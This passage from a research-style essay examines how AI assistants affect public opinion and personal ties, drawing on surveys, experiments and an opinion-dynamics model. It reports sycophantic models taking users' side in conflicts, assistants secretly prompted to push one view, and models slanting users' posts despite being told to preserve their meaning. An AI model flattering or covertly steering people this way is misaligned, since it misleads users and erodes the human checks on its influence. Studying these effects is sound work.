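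Assistants could also widen what people hear in more ordinary ways. The Reuters Institute found that among people who used chatbots for news, 35% valued them for compiling stories from different outlets, 33% valued them for translating news into their preferred language, and 30% used them to make news easier to understand. A summary of several foreign newspapers adds variety for someone who used to read one local paper, though a scholar who used to read them all in full would lose some.

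Two essays have turned such observations into a general argument. Dylan Matthews's *Pro-social media* distinguishes media that divide a population's sense of reality, such as the printing press and social media, from media that unify it, such as American network television, and puts chatbots in the second group. Its main example is a dispute on X after an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Users asked Grok, the assistant built by Elon Musk's company xAI, whether she had tried to run the agent over. Grok answered that she had not, which annoyed many conservatives, and Matthews found that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers. The models learn from very similar text, so Matthews expects them to keep agreeing on basic facts.

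The philosopher Dan Williams went further in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (2026), writing that language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion" after social media had shifted it toward the public (quoted in Roper, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, 2026). Assistants can answer a person's particular questions patiently, without the condescension that people often sense in experts. *AI ↔ Social Media?* recounts a Financial Times analysis that offered some support. Drawing on a large US election survey, the analysis presented social media as populist and polarizing and AI as the reverse. Even Grok nudged users toward the center-right and away from the extremes.

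Critics object that this assumes chatbots give everyone the same answer. UnHerd (2026) points to sycophancy, and adds that simulated users are an unproven substitute for real ones. Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, expect companies that depend on advertising to tune AI for attention, as social media companies did. The Texan's assistant leaned slightly toward the Texan's party. Matthews also considers sycophancy the main reason for doubt, but suspects it becomes serious only for a minority of users after long conversations.

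On present evidence, the optimists are probably right about isolated factual questions. Their case is weaker for personal matters and for assistants that remember a lot about the user, where experts often have no consensus for answers to converge on.

### Convergence and dependence

If the optimists are right, assistants will give most people more accurate views by correcting what they see elsewhere. The assistant would then be a check on social media feeds, partisan television and the user's own mistakes, but not on itself. If the provider made the assistant less accurate, or failed to notice an error, the correction would have to come from another source.

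People might sensibly rely on one assistant instead of comparing sources themselves. Suppose someone has three independent sources, each right 80% of the time, and believes whatever at least two of them report. They will be right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. An assistant that is right 95% of the time does better on its own, with less effort. But if everyone relies on the assistant, they are all wrong about the same 5%, so they can't correct one another as people whose sources make different mistakes can.

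The 95% can also change. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues ran a similar experiment but told GPT-4o to argue for a conspiracy theory in some conversations and against it in others. A version without safety training raised belief about as much as it lowered it, and the standard version had similar effects. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theories. The corrective effect therefore depended on instructions that a provider could quickly change.

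Crude changes to an assistant tend to attract attention. Grok once called itself "MechaHitler", and people noticed because the posts were public and outrageous. If an assistant gradually became less likely to mention its provider's lawsuits, the change would be less obvious. Users could learn of it only from a newspaper or researcher whose work they still saw outside the assistant.

Convergence among sources can do harm even when it is honest. According to Matthews, 90% of the American televisions in use at dinnertime in the mid-1960s were tuned to one of three network newscasts, which relied heavily on officials and treated views outside a narrow range as suspect. In 1961 the head of CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for editorializing in favor of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation on interstate buses. Zaller found that while political leaders largely agreed on the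 Vietnam War, the Americans who followed the news most closely were the most likely to support it, because that was the message they received. According to the Ukrainian site Hvylya, Dan Williams concedes that experts are often biased and wrong and that language models could reduce the diversity of views in society.

Convergence therefore works as a check only if enough people and institutions can still discover when the shared view is wrong and can then reach everyone else. A few thousand journalists, scientists and readers who go to original sources may be enough, provided that their corrections get into the assistants' answers.

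Those people need an income, and part of it comes from the visits that AI summaries reduce. The Nation Thailand's *Social media overtakes news websites as AI reshapes global media* cites Chartbeat data showing that Google search traffic to more than 2,500 news websites fell by 33% in the year to November 2025, and by 38% in the United States. AI was not the only cause. Some publishers earn money by licensing their work to AI companies, but this makes them financially dependent on companies they should also be investigating. If journalists don't uncover a local scandal, an assistant cannot report it.

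## Friends and family as a check

A user who never reads a newspaper may still hear the news from a friend who does. On private matters, friends and relatives are often the only people who can contradict an assistant. But they can limit its influence only if they know or think something different from what it says and the user still talks to them about the subject.

### Opinion leaders and witnesses

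The best-known theory of how personal ties limit the media's influence comes from a study of the 1940 election in Erie County, Ohio. Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet interviewed voters repeatedly during the campaign. They found that people talked about politics more often than they read or listened to political media, and that the conversations were more likely to change their votes. They proposed a two-step flow, in which ideas pass from the media to "opinion leaders", who follow the news closely, and from them to everyone else.

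Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld developed the theory in *Personal Influence* (1955), after researchers asked about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, who or what had influenced their decisions. They concluded that face-to-face contact had more influence than the media. People are often wrong about what influenced them, so interviews are weak evidence for this conclusion. Critics also pointed out that many people hear of new events and products directly from the media. The theory is more convincing as an account of how people interpret news than of how they first learn of it.

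The two-step flow can also spread the media's influence. An opinion leader who has read a slanted account may pass it on, and friends may believe it more readily because it comes from someone they know. In the Reuters Institute's survey, the people who followed the news most intensively were more likely to get some of it from chatbots, so some opinion leaders are probably among the first to get news from an assistant. They also tend to have many other sources to compare it with, so for now the effect on their friends may be small.

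In personal matters, friends also act as witnesses. The psychologist Leon Festinger argued in 1954 that people who cannot test an opinion directly test it against the opinions of others. An assistant can do little to test a user's opinion of a quarrel it knows only from the user's account. If the user says their sister ruined a birthday dinner, a cousin who was there may remember that the user arrived an hour late and in a bad mood. A more capable assistant might ask better questions, but it would still depend on what the user told it. Friends may also notice over several months that someone has become more suspicious of other people, a change that is hard to see in oneself.

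### What one dissenter can do

Solomon Asch's *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) describes experiments on how people resist a group that is plainly wrong. Seven to nine male students compared the lengths of lines and announced their answers aloud. All but one were secretly working with the researchers and gave the same wrong answer in 12 of 18 rounds. The 123 real subjects accepted the group's answer 36.8% of the time in those rounds, while people who judged the lines without this pressure made mistakes less than 1% of the time. When one other person in the room answered correctly, subjects made a quarter as many errors.

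Even a dissenter who was wrong helped subjects resist the group. In one version, the dissenter chose a line further from the correct length than the group's choice, and subjects' errors still fell to 9%. Asch also tried withdrawing a truthful partner's support after six rounds. If the partner began giving the group's answers, subjects yielded about as often as if they had faced a unanimous group from the start. Errors rose less when the partner left for an appointment. By analogy, a user might lose more when a friend who used to question an assistant starts repeating it than when a friend moves away.

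The analogy is loose, though. Subjects answered correctly almost two thirds of the time even against a unanimous group, and they erred only 3.6% of the time against a single opponent. An assistant is also a single voice, although some users may trust it more than they would trust a fellow student. Many of the subjects who yielded suspected that the group was wrong but went along anyway. That pressure to conform is weaker when a user talks to an assistant, because nobody else is listening.

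James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson studied something closer to media influence in *Framing and Deliberation* (2003). Participants read one of two versions of an article about a proposal to reform campaign finance. One version presented the issue as a matter of free speech, and the other as a matter of limiting special interests. The version influenced people's opinion of the reform if they did not discuss the article or discussed it only with others who had read the same version. When a discussion group included readers of both versions, the effect disappeared.

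Talking therefore limited the article's influence only when group members brought different considerations, which in this case came from what they had read. A friend who gets their news elsewhere might be a useful check even if they share the user's politics, and different politics might help less than expected if both rely on the same source. The experiment gives little evidence about long-term influence, because the article's effect had faded after ten days even without a mixed conversation.

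A simple calculation shows why the number of confidants matters. Suppose a user discusses a problem with *k* friends, and each of them independently has a probability *q* of raising an objection to what the assistant said. The chance that the user hears at least one objection is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

If *q* is 0.3, the chance is 66% with three friends, 51% with two and 30% with one. Losing one of three friends lowers the chance by 15 percentage points, while losing an only friend lowers it by 30. People with few friends to ask are therefore most at risk from losing a friend's advice. The formula holds only if the friends form their views separately. If all three have consulted the same assistant, they may be little better as a check than one friend.

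### Whether AI is displacing conversation

Displacement means that AI use replaces conversation with other people. It does not occur when someone chats with an assistant on a bus ride they would otherwise have spent looking out of the window. To measure displacement, researchers would have to compare how much a person talks to others with how much they would have talked without AI.

Measuring how much people talk with each other can also miss whether friends can still check an AI's advice. A student might see her friends as often as ever but take every worry about her boyfriend to ChatGPT instead of to them. Her social life would look healthy in a survey, but her friends could no longer correct bad advice about him.

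There is little sign that AI is replacing friendship altogether in the largest recent survey on the subject. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Of these, 68% had asked AI for advice, 33% had used it as a companion, and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if the other 7% had all used AI as a companion, about 26% of respondents had both an AI companion and a strong in-person friendship, which is roughly four fifths of those who had used AI as a companion.

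In most countries, young people were more likely to rate their AI companionship as medium in quality than as high or low. But almost half of the Australians who had AI friends rated the relationship highly, compared with 12% in Poland.

People who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness. There are at least three possible reasons:

- Lonely people may turn to AI because they have fewer people to talk to.
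- Time with AI may make people lonelier, for instance by replacing evenings with friends.
- Something else, such as moving to a new town or being ill, may lead to both.

The survey questioned people only once, so it cannot separate these explanations, and the researchers warned against treating the link as cause and effect. They also said their results do not establish whether AI companionship adds to human relationships or replaces them. Following the same people for several years would show which came first, though an illness or a move could still affect both.

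Other surveys give very different figures for emotional use of AI, partly because their questions differ. For example, asking a chatbot how to apologize to a friend could count as emotional use in one survey and ordinary advice in another. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) puts significant emotional or social use at 27% of US adults who use the internet, compared with the one in ten adults who told Pew they used chatbots for emotional support. Pew found that 12% of US teenagers turn to chatbots for emotional support or guidance, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think*.

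Two surveys come closer to measuring whether people take particular subjects to AI instead of to friends. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites one in which 30% of teenagers said they talked to AI instead of real people for "serious conversations". The other, by the Christian youth organization Young Life, covered adolescents and young adults in 11 countries. More than a third had an AI companion, and most of that group found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026).

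These answers suggest that some displacement is happening, but they don't show how much. A teenager who once asked a chatbot about a family argument and one who no longer confides in anyone might both say yes to the first question. Some of the serious conversations would also never have happened with a person. A teenager who is afraid to tell their parents that they are gay may have nobody else to ask. In that case AI hasn't displaced a conversation with a person, but the teenager still has nobody who can correct its advice.

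### Trials of chatbot use and loneliness

Randomized trials can avoid the problem of lonely people choosing AI if they assign some people to use a chatbot and others to do something else. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), by OpenAI and MIT researchers, reports a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Because every participant used the chatbot, the trial could compare ways of using it but not show what would have happened without it.

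By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely but also socialized a little less with other people. The study had no group that didn't use the chatbot, so either change might have had another cause. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended conversations did, but also tended to make them less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to use it beyond a small daily minimum, so this comparison has the same weakness as the Gallup survey. People who felt lonely that month may have chosen to talk to ChatGPT more.

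*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games. It found no significant difference between the two groups' social health or relationships. Within the chatbot group, people who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported that it affected their dealings with friends and family more. These are correlations, so they do not prove that seeing a chatbot as humanlike changes anyone's relationships.

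The main result is somewhat reassuring, but the trial was small. If the two groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison would often miss a difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. That threshold is more than three times the effect that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out on Facebook. Ten minutes a day for three weeks is also closer to trying out a companion than relying on one, and word games don't do much to replace a friend either.

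In a week-long experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot, and on most days they were also less lonely than a control group. The sessions helped more than they had expected. In another of the paper's experiments, the chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. The researchers measured loneliness right after the sessions, so the results are good evidence of short-term relief, but they don't show that people's friendships improved or that they felt better months later.

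These trials are compatible. A chatbot could make people feel better the same evening, have no effect on their friendships after three weeks, and still displace conversation among those who use it for hours a day over several years. The trials provide little evidence about that last group. A further experiment could help people who already rely heavily on AI use it less, then measure whether they talk to others more or just become lonelier.

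### Flattering advice about conflicts

How AI use affects friendships also depends on the advice people receive. Cheng and colleagues compared 11 AI models with people who gave advice online, mostly Reddit users and professional columnists. For one test, they picked 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum in which people described a conflict and asked whether they were in the wrong, and the forum had judged that they were. On average, the models took the poster's side in 51% of these cases. The tests ran from March to August 2025, and newer models may be less sycophantic.

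Cheng and colleagues then tested how such advice affects the people who receive it. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds of conversation. For half of them, the researchers instructed the model to treat the user's behavior as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". For the others, it treated the same kind of behavior as unacceptable. Compared with those who met the critical version, people who talked to the flattering one:

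- rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale;
- scored about half a point lower on willingness to apologize, make amends or change their behavior;
- trusted the model 8% to 9% more;
- were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

In a second experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read one reply from an AI. The effects on their judgment were larger, at about two points for how much they felt in the right and nearly one and a half for their willingness to repair the relationship. Cheng and colleagues (2026) later published the work in *Science* with a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

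Flattering replies mentioned the other person in the conflict less often and were less likely to address that person's point of view. A good friend might instead ask what the sister was going through that week. Participants also described the flattering model as objective or unbiased about as often as they did the critical one, so many apparently did not recognize the flattery.

The experiments compared flattery with criticism, not with neutral advice, so part of the difference may come from the critical model making people more willing to apologize. They also measured only what people said they would do, not whether anyone apologized or whether the effect lasted.

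Strangers on Reddit may also judge people more harshly than most people's friends do. Someone who tells a close friend about a fight with their sister will often hear that the sister was unreasonable. To learn whether replacing friends with AI makes advice more flattering, researchers would need to describe the same conflicts to both and compare their answers. But a friend has some reasons to be honest that an assistant lacks. The friend may know the sister, will have to listen to the next complaint, and may remember that last year's quarrel went the same way.

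Even with these reservations, the findings suggest two ways sycophantic advice could displace friends and family. People may go back to the assistant because they prefer its answers, as some users later protested to keep GPT-4o. They may also refuse to apologize to a friend, lose the friendship, and have one fewer person to turn to. Training on user ratings could strengthen both effects, since participants rated the flattering answers as better. Nobody has yet followed people long enough to find out whether either effect happens on a large scale.

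### Practice for human relationships

AI assistants can also strengthen the social ties that limit their influence. *Rehearsal* (Shaikh et al., 2024) tested a system that let people practice a difficult conversation with a simulated opponent and suggested better ways to respond. Forty participants either practiced with the system or studied the same ideas from lecture material, then had a conflict with an actor working with the researchers. Those who had practiced used 67% fewer of the competitive tactics that escalate a conflict, and twice as many cooperative ones. The sample was small, and an actor is easier to face than an angry relative. But participants had no help from the system during the conflict itself, so they had learned something from the practice.

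Companion apps may also encourage some people to seek human company. For *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. The students were lonelier than typical students, but far more of them said Replika had stimulated their human relationships than said it had displaced those relationships. Their answers may be inaccurate, since they may have wanted to defend their choice to use Replika or may not have noticed that they had drifted away from friends. Still, the survey is a reason not to assume that time with a companion app always replaces time with friends.

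The purpose of the conversation seems to matter more than how warm or humanlike the assistant is. Practicing an apology with an assistant leads to a conversation with the other person, while asking for reassurance that no apology is necessary tends to prevent that conversation. A user may prefer the reassurance, so an assistant that does whatever its user asks will sometimes weaken a relationship it could have helped repair.

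### A user whose only confidant is an assistant

Suppose someone moves to a new city after a divorce and, over a year, comes to confide only in an assistant. They describe their day to it every evening. The assistant is honest and doesn't flatter them. It always recommends talking to friends, and the user agrees every time but never calls anyone.

If the assistant misjudges something, such as by concluding that the former spouse was manipulative, nobody is there to disagree. Recommending that the user see friends does not provide the correction a friend would. The user may also trust the mistaken judgment more because the assistant's advice is usually excellent. A regulator or researcher who read the conversations might find nothing to object to, since the advice is generally good and the user would endorse it.

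Whether the assistant has caused this isolation depends on what the user would have done without it. A user who would have spent the evenings alone anyway may well be better off with it. But if loneliness would eventually have led the user to call an old friend, the assistant has displaced that friend. The neuroscientist John Cacioppo compared loneliness to hunger because it pushes people to look for company. Talking to the assistant every night could relieve the feeling and weaken that push, even if the assistant always encourages the user to go out.

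User ratings would not reveal the problem. The user might rate the suggestion to call a friend highly because it sounds caring and requires nothing of them. If the suggestion worked, the nightly conversations might become shorter or stop, and a provider that rewarded time spent would treat that as a failure. A human therapist may also be a client's only confidant for a while, but they usually meet for about an hour a week, whereas the assistant is available at any hour for as long as the user wants. The therapist also has professional duties and often colleagues to consult about the case.

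A better test of such an assistant is whether its users have more contact with other people after a few months. A provider could randomly assign isolated users to receive either general encouragement or practical help, such as finding a local choir or planning what to say to the old friend, and then ask both groups whom they had talked to. Practical help seems more likely to get the user to call the friend. It might also include drafting the first message, which would give AI a part in that conversation too.

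## When AI also carries messages between people

A tie between two people is mediated when AI drafts, polishes, summarizes or explains what one of them tells the other, and unmediated when they talk or write to each other directly. Unlike displacement, mediation leaves the two people in touch. For example, an assistant that drafts a lonely user's first message to an old friend may restore the tie, but it also chooses some of the words the friend reads.

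Suppose the Texan's friend, who votes the other way, sends a long message about the Senate race. An AI assistant may have polished the message before the friend sent it, and the Texan's phone may shorten it to one line. Either step could change the friend's argument. The two could avoid this by meeting for coffee, although AI may still have influenced the friend's opinion.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

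*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a one-sided writing assistant changes what people write and think. The researchers asked 1,506 US adults to reply to an online discussion about whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote without AI help. The others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that had been secretly prompted to argue for one side. They could accept the suggestions word by word or keep typing.

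- Text: People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side, according to independent judges who rated each sentence.
- Attitude: In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favored social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Both effects were about 0.2 standard deviations.
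- Awareness: Only 10% of people whose views matched the assistant's noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced. Among people it contradicted, 30% did.

Laziness does not fully explain the result. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the task wrote posts that favored the assistant's view. But the survey came minutes after the writing, so it can't show whether any change lasted. The researchers also chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views and made the assistant much more one-sided than an ordinary product.

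A 2026 follow-up used more contested topics, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, it involved more than 2,500 people, and those who saw biased suggestions moved almost half a point toward the AI's position on a five-point scale. People who accepted none of the suggestions moved too. Roughly three quarters of those with AI support called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that warning participants about the AI, before or after they wrote, did not weaken the effect.

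*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how AI suggestions could influence even people who reject them. Researchers interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them. Suggestions appeared within a second or two of a pause, often before the writers had worked out what to say next. The writers stopped producing their own ideas and began judging the AI's, and they tended to accept whatever did not contradict their views. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted several criticisms because they seemed true. The writers felt in control because they could always delete the text. In 1,291 sessions from the earlier experiment, the topics that the AI suggested were also more likely to appear in people's posts, even after the researchers accounted for text copied from the suggestions.

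Suggested replies could make friends less useful as witnesses. If the cousin who was at the birthday dinner sees a suggested sympathetic reply before thinking back to the evening, they may send a version of it and leave out what they saw. Nobody has tested this with friends, and a cousin who remembers the evening vividly might ignore the suggestion.

### How AI-assisted writers come across

AI also changes how readers see the writer. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 UK adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version of each paragraph using that person's rating of the proposal, their notes or their full paragraph. The researchers told participants to edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but participants changed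 it only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own 63% of the time.

About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them. On 100-point scales, the AI-assisted versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident and 3.7 points less angry. Most writers had said they did not want AI to make them look more extreme, but approved text that did.

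Röttger and colleagues tested several remedies in later experiments. Warning writers about the distortion changed neither how often they edited the text nor how often they preferred it. Telling the AI to preserve the writer's position did not significantly help. Distortion fell when the AI produced several drafts and a model trained on readers' ratings picked the one it predicted would distort the writer's position least. This cut the added extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, but the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI's version also fell, from 59% to 49%. A provider that tunes its assistant on user approval would therefore have little reason to adopt this remedy.

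AI help can also make an objection more persuasive. In another of the experiments, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further than the writers' own paragraphs did. If the Texan's friend has an assistant polish an argument, the Texan may take it more seriously. But the advantage was 2.9 points where AI had greatly changed how the writer came across, and the researchers detected no advantage where it had changed this only a little. The Texan might therefore be responding partly to a stronger position than the friend holds. Readers in these experiments were strangers, and a friend who knows how someone normally writes might notice that the message had been changed.

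### Bias in ordinary editing

An assistant can slant a message toward one side without being instructed to. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine language models from five families improve real tweets or turn people's short arguments into social media posts. The texts covered 13 contested topics, and the researchers instructed every model to keep the user's voice and meaning. Automatic classifiers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor), and the researchers measured bias as the edited text's score minus the original's.

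All nine models introduced biases in a consistent direction on most topics. Google's Gemma 3 12B made tweets more favorable to feminism, abortion, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and less favorable to atheism. This pattern is not a simple liberal slant, and part of it may arise because polished writing tends to sound positive about whatever it discusses. Models from different companies had largely similar biases. A model's stated opinion only moderately predicted how it edited, so asking an assistant for its views is a poor way to check its editing for bias. On atheism, for example, the models tended to express a favorable opinion but edit posts to be less favorable.

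The main analysis left out the many posts that changed sides entirely, assuming that users would probably reject them. Gemma 3 12B turned 61% of the tweets against feminism into posts that the classifiers scored as supportive, but did the reverse with only 0.4% of the supportive tweets. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 19% and 0.9%. Some reversals came from misread sarcasm. One tweet mocked alarm about ice cracking in summer and carried a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Another model rewrote it as an earnest warning with a hashtag for climate action.

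The classifiers agreed with human labels on about 87% of the tweets, but they sometimes seem to have scored tone rather than opinion. When a model reworded a tweet asking Clinton's campaign to stop emailing in a more cheerful tone, the classifiers scored it as much more supportive of her. Still, when Tsirtsis and colleagues told Gemma to hold conservative or liberal views, the scores moved in the expected directions. The evidence is therefore better for the direction of the biases than for their exact size. Tsirtsis and colleagues did not have users decide whether to accept the edits or ask readers whether the edited posts changed their minds.

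### An invisible neighbor

To study how small edits might spread, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a model of social influence that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. In the original, people partly keep the opinion they started with and partly move toward the opinions of those around them. The new version places an AI between them:

x(t+1) = λx(0) + (1 − λ)W f(x(t))

where

- x(t) is the list of everyone's opinions at step t, each between 0 (against) and 1 (in favor);
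- x(0) is the list of innate opinions, which people start with and never entirely abandon;
- λ is stubbornness, the weight people give to their innate opinion (it can vary between people, but a single value keeps the algebra simple);
- W is a table of who influences whom, in which each row shows how one person divides their attention among others and adds up to 1;
- f is what the AI does to an opinion on its way from one person to another.

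The simplest version of f is

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

Here m is the share of the original opinion that the AI preserves, and ν is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion it leaves unchanged. If m is 0.9 and ν is 0.8, a friend's opinion of 0.4 arrives as 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.44.

Putting this f into the first equation, and using the fact that each row of W adds up to 1, gives

x(t+1) = λx(0) + (1 − λ)mWx(t) + (1 − λ)(1 − m)ν

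The part containing Wx(t) represents the influence of other people's real opinions, which is weaker than before because m is less than 1. The part containing ν is the same for everyone at every step. It is exactly what the original model would produce if each person had one more friend who always held the opinion ν and received a share 1 − m of their social attention. Tsirtsis and colleagues call this an "invisible neighbor", which a person could leave out even if they listed every friend who had influenced them.

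The effect on average opinion follows in a few lines. Call the average innate opinion x₀ and the average at which opinions settle X. Suppose that everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others. W then drops out of the average, and

X = λx₀ + (1 − λ)[mX + (1 − m)ν]

Collecting the terms in X and subtracting x₀ gives

X − x₀ = (1 − λ)/[λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)] × (1 − m)(ν − x₀)

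Without the AI, X would equal x₀. The expression (1 − m)(ν − x₀) is the one-off bias, the average change from editing everyone's innate opinion once. The fraction before it is how much the network multiplies that bias. It is greater than 1 whenever m(1 − λ) > λ, so the network amplifies the bias when people are not very stubborn and the AI alters each message only a little. An edited message changes its reader's opinion, and the AI then edits the next message that reader writes, which already reflects the change.

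### Simulations on real networks

Real networks are less tidy, so Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on parts of the Twitter, Facebook and Google Plus networks. The Twitter data contained about 81,000 users and 1.8 million follower connections. The researchers invented the users' innate opinions and stubbornness but estimated f from Gemma's edits, without assuming it was a straight line. They then picked some users at random and had all of those users' posts go through the AI.

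In the main abortion simulation, average opinion began on the "against" side and stayed there if nobody used the AI. As more users adopted the AI, average opinion became more favorable. With 60% of users adopting, the shift was largest when users were not very stubborn, when their opinions were almost evenly split, and when the AI favored the minority. In the most extreme combination of settings, the network moved average opinion 8.9 times as far as the one-off bias. Average opinion settled in every network, although some individuals on Twitter and Google Plus kept changing theirs.

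These simulations use real connections, but they cannot measure how strongly people influence one another online. They treat a follower who never reads someone's posts as influenced by that person. The figure of 8.9 is therefore best read as evidence that amplification can be large under the model's rules, and it gives little indication of how large amplification is on any actual platform.

### Friends who use the same assistant

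A simpler calculation, which is an illustration and not a result from Tsirtsis and colleagues, shows what happens to friends as a check. Suppose everyone mixes equally, so each person hears the average opinion of the whole population, X. Everyone has an innate opinion of 0.4 about some policy, and λ is 0.2. Users of an assistant with a neutral point of 0.8 give it one tenth of their social weight, and other people give it none. Opinions then settle at

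user = 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × (0.9X + 0.1 × 0.8)

non-user = 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8X

If a fraction p of people use the assistant, X is p times the user's opinion plus (1 − p) times the non-user's, which works out as

X = (0.4 + 0.32p)/(1 + 0.4p)

| Share of people using the assistant | A user settles at | A non-user settles at | Average opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single person | 0.432 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
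| 10% | 0.443 | 0.412 | 0.415 |
| 50% | 0.480 | 0.453 | 0.467 |
| 100% | 0.514 | – | 0.514 |

A user gives the assistant the same weight in every row, but it moves a user by 0.032 when no one else uses it and by 0.114 when everyone does, about three and a half times as far. Friends who don't use the assistant pull a user back toward 0.4, and that pull weakens as the number of such friends falls. When half the population uses the assistant, even a non-user moves by 0.053, which is further than a lone user moves.

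In this example the assistant affects what its users hear, whereas in the simulations by Tsirtsis and colleagues it changed what its users posted. Under equal mixing, the average opinion is the same either way. But if the assistant changes outgoing messages, users and non-users settle at the same opinion, which is 0.467 when half of people use the assistant. Refusing to use AI would then offer no special protection, because everyone would still read messages it had edited.

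Direct conversation reduces the assistant's influence. If everyone used the assistant for half of their social contact and dealt with people directly for the rest, average opinion would settle at 0.467 instead of 0.514. That halves the mediated share but removes only about 40% of the shift, because people carry opinions from mediated conversations into direct ones.

Stubbornness matters at least as much. If λ were 0.5, universal use would move opinion by only 0.036, compared with 0.02 for a lone user. λ is probably high for people's choice of party and lower for a local planning dispute they have just heard about.

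### How far the assumptions hold

The model treats the AI's bias as fixed, but providers can change the neutral point at will when they update their products. Gemma's bias in favor of abortion weakened and eventually reversed as Tsirtsis and colleagues told it to be more conservative, and they traced a slant in how Grok explains posts on X to a single line of X's instructions. A provider might also train its assistant on what users write or approve, which could bring ν closer to what users already think and reduce the AI's pull on their opinions. But if the assistant's earlier edits had changed those opinions, it would be learning partly from views it had helped shape.

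Nobody in the model reacts against the AI. Real users who discovered a slant might ignore the assistant or move away from its position out of annoyance. In the co-writing experiments few people noticed the slant, so backlash seems more likely against crude bias than against slight edits. Tsirtsis and colleagues also tested a version of the model in which people stop using AI as their opinions become stronger, and found that the more readily people stopped, the further average opinion moved in the AI's direction.

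Outside facts are missing too. Suppose, in the illustration where everyone uses the assistant, that people also give one tenth of their social weight to a newspaper that stays at 0.4. Average opinion would settle at 0.489 instead of 0.514, so the newspaper would remove about a fifth of the shift. With three tenths of the weight, average opinion would settle at 0.462. A newspaper that people read directly acts as a second stubborn neighbor, but it has less effect if they read it only through the assistant's summary. Events can have a stronger effect still, since a factory closure may change opinions about trade regardless of what people write to each other.

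The straight-line version of f also fits poorly with the findings of Röttger and colleagues. It brings opinions closer together by pulling everyone toward a single neutral point, but the AI-assisted writers in their study seemed more extreme. If AI edits exaggerate opinions on both sides, the average might hardly move while people come to think they disagree more than they do. AI could also both shift the average and make people overestimate their disagreement, if it exaggerates most opinions but exaggerates one side's more.

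Other theories of social influence would give different results. *Opinion Dynamics* (Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan, 2025) reviews more than a dozen models. In one family, people switch to whatever opinion most of their contacts hold. Friends who mostly disagree with the AI would then completely block the effect of a slight bias, but the same bias could completely change the mind of someone whose friends are almost evenly divided.

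People also exchange reasons, which are lost when a model represents each opinion as a single number. *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun, 2026) simulated discussions among 50 AI agents, some of which stubbornly kept an extreme opinion. With ten stubborn agents, the others' opinions moved by 1.5 to 1.9 points on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with about 0.5 in the Friedkin–Johnsen model. The others also adopted the stubborn agents' wording, even where their opinions moved only moderately. But on three of the four topics, opinions moved by at least 0.66 points without any stubborn agents, presumably because of the language model's own leanings. The experiment is poor evidence about people, who may be much harder to persuade than AI agents. It would be more relevant if assistants began to negotiate or exchange messages on their users' behalf.

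### Two assistants that lean opposite ways

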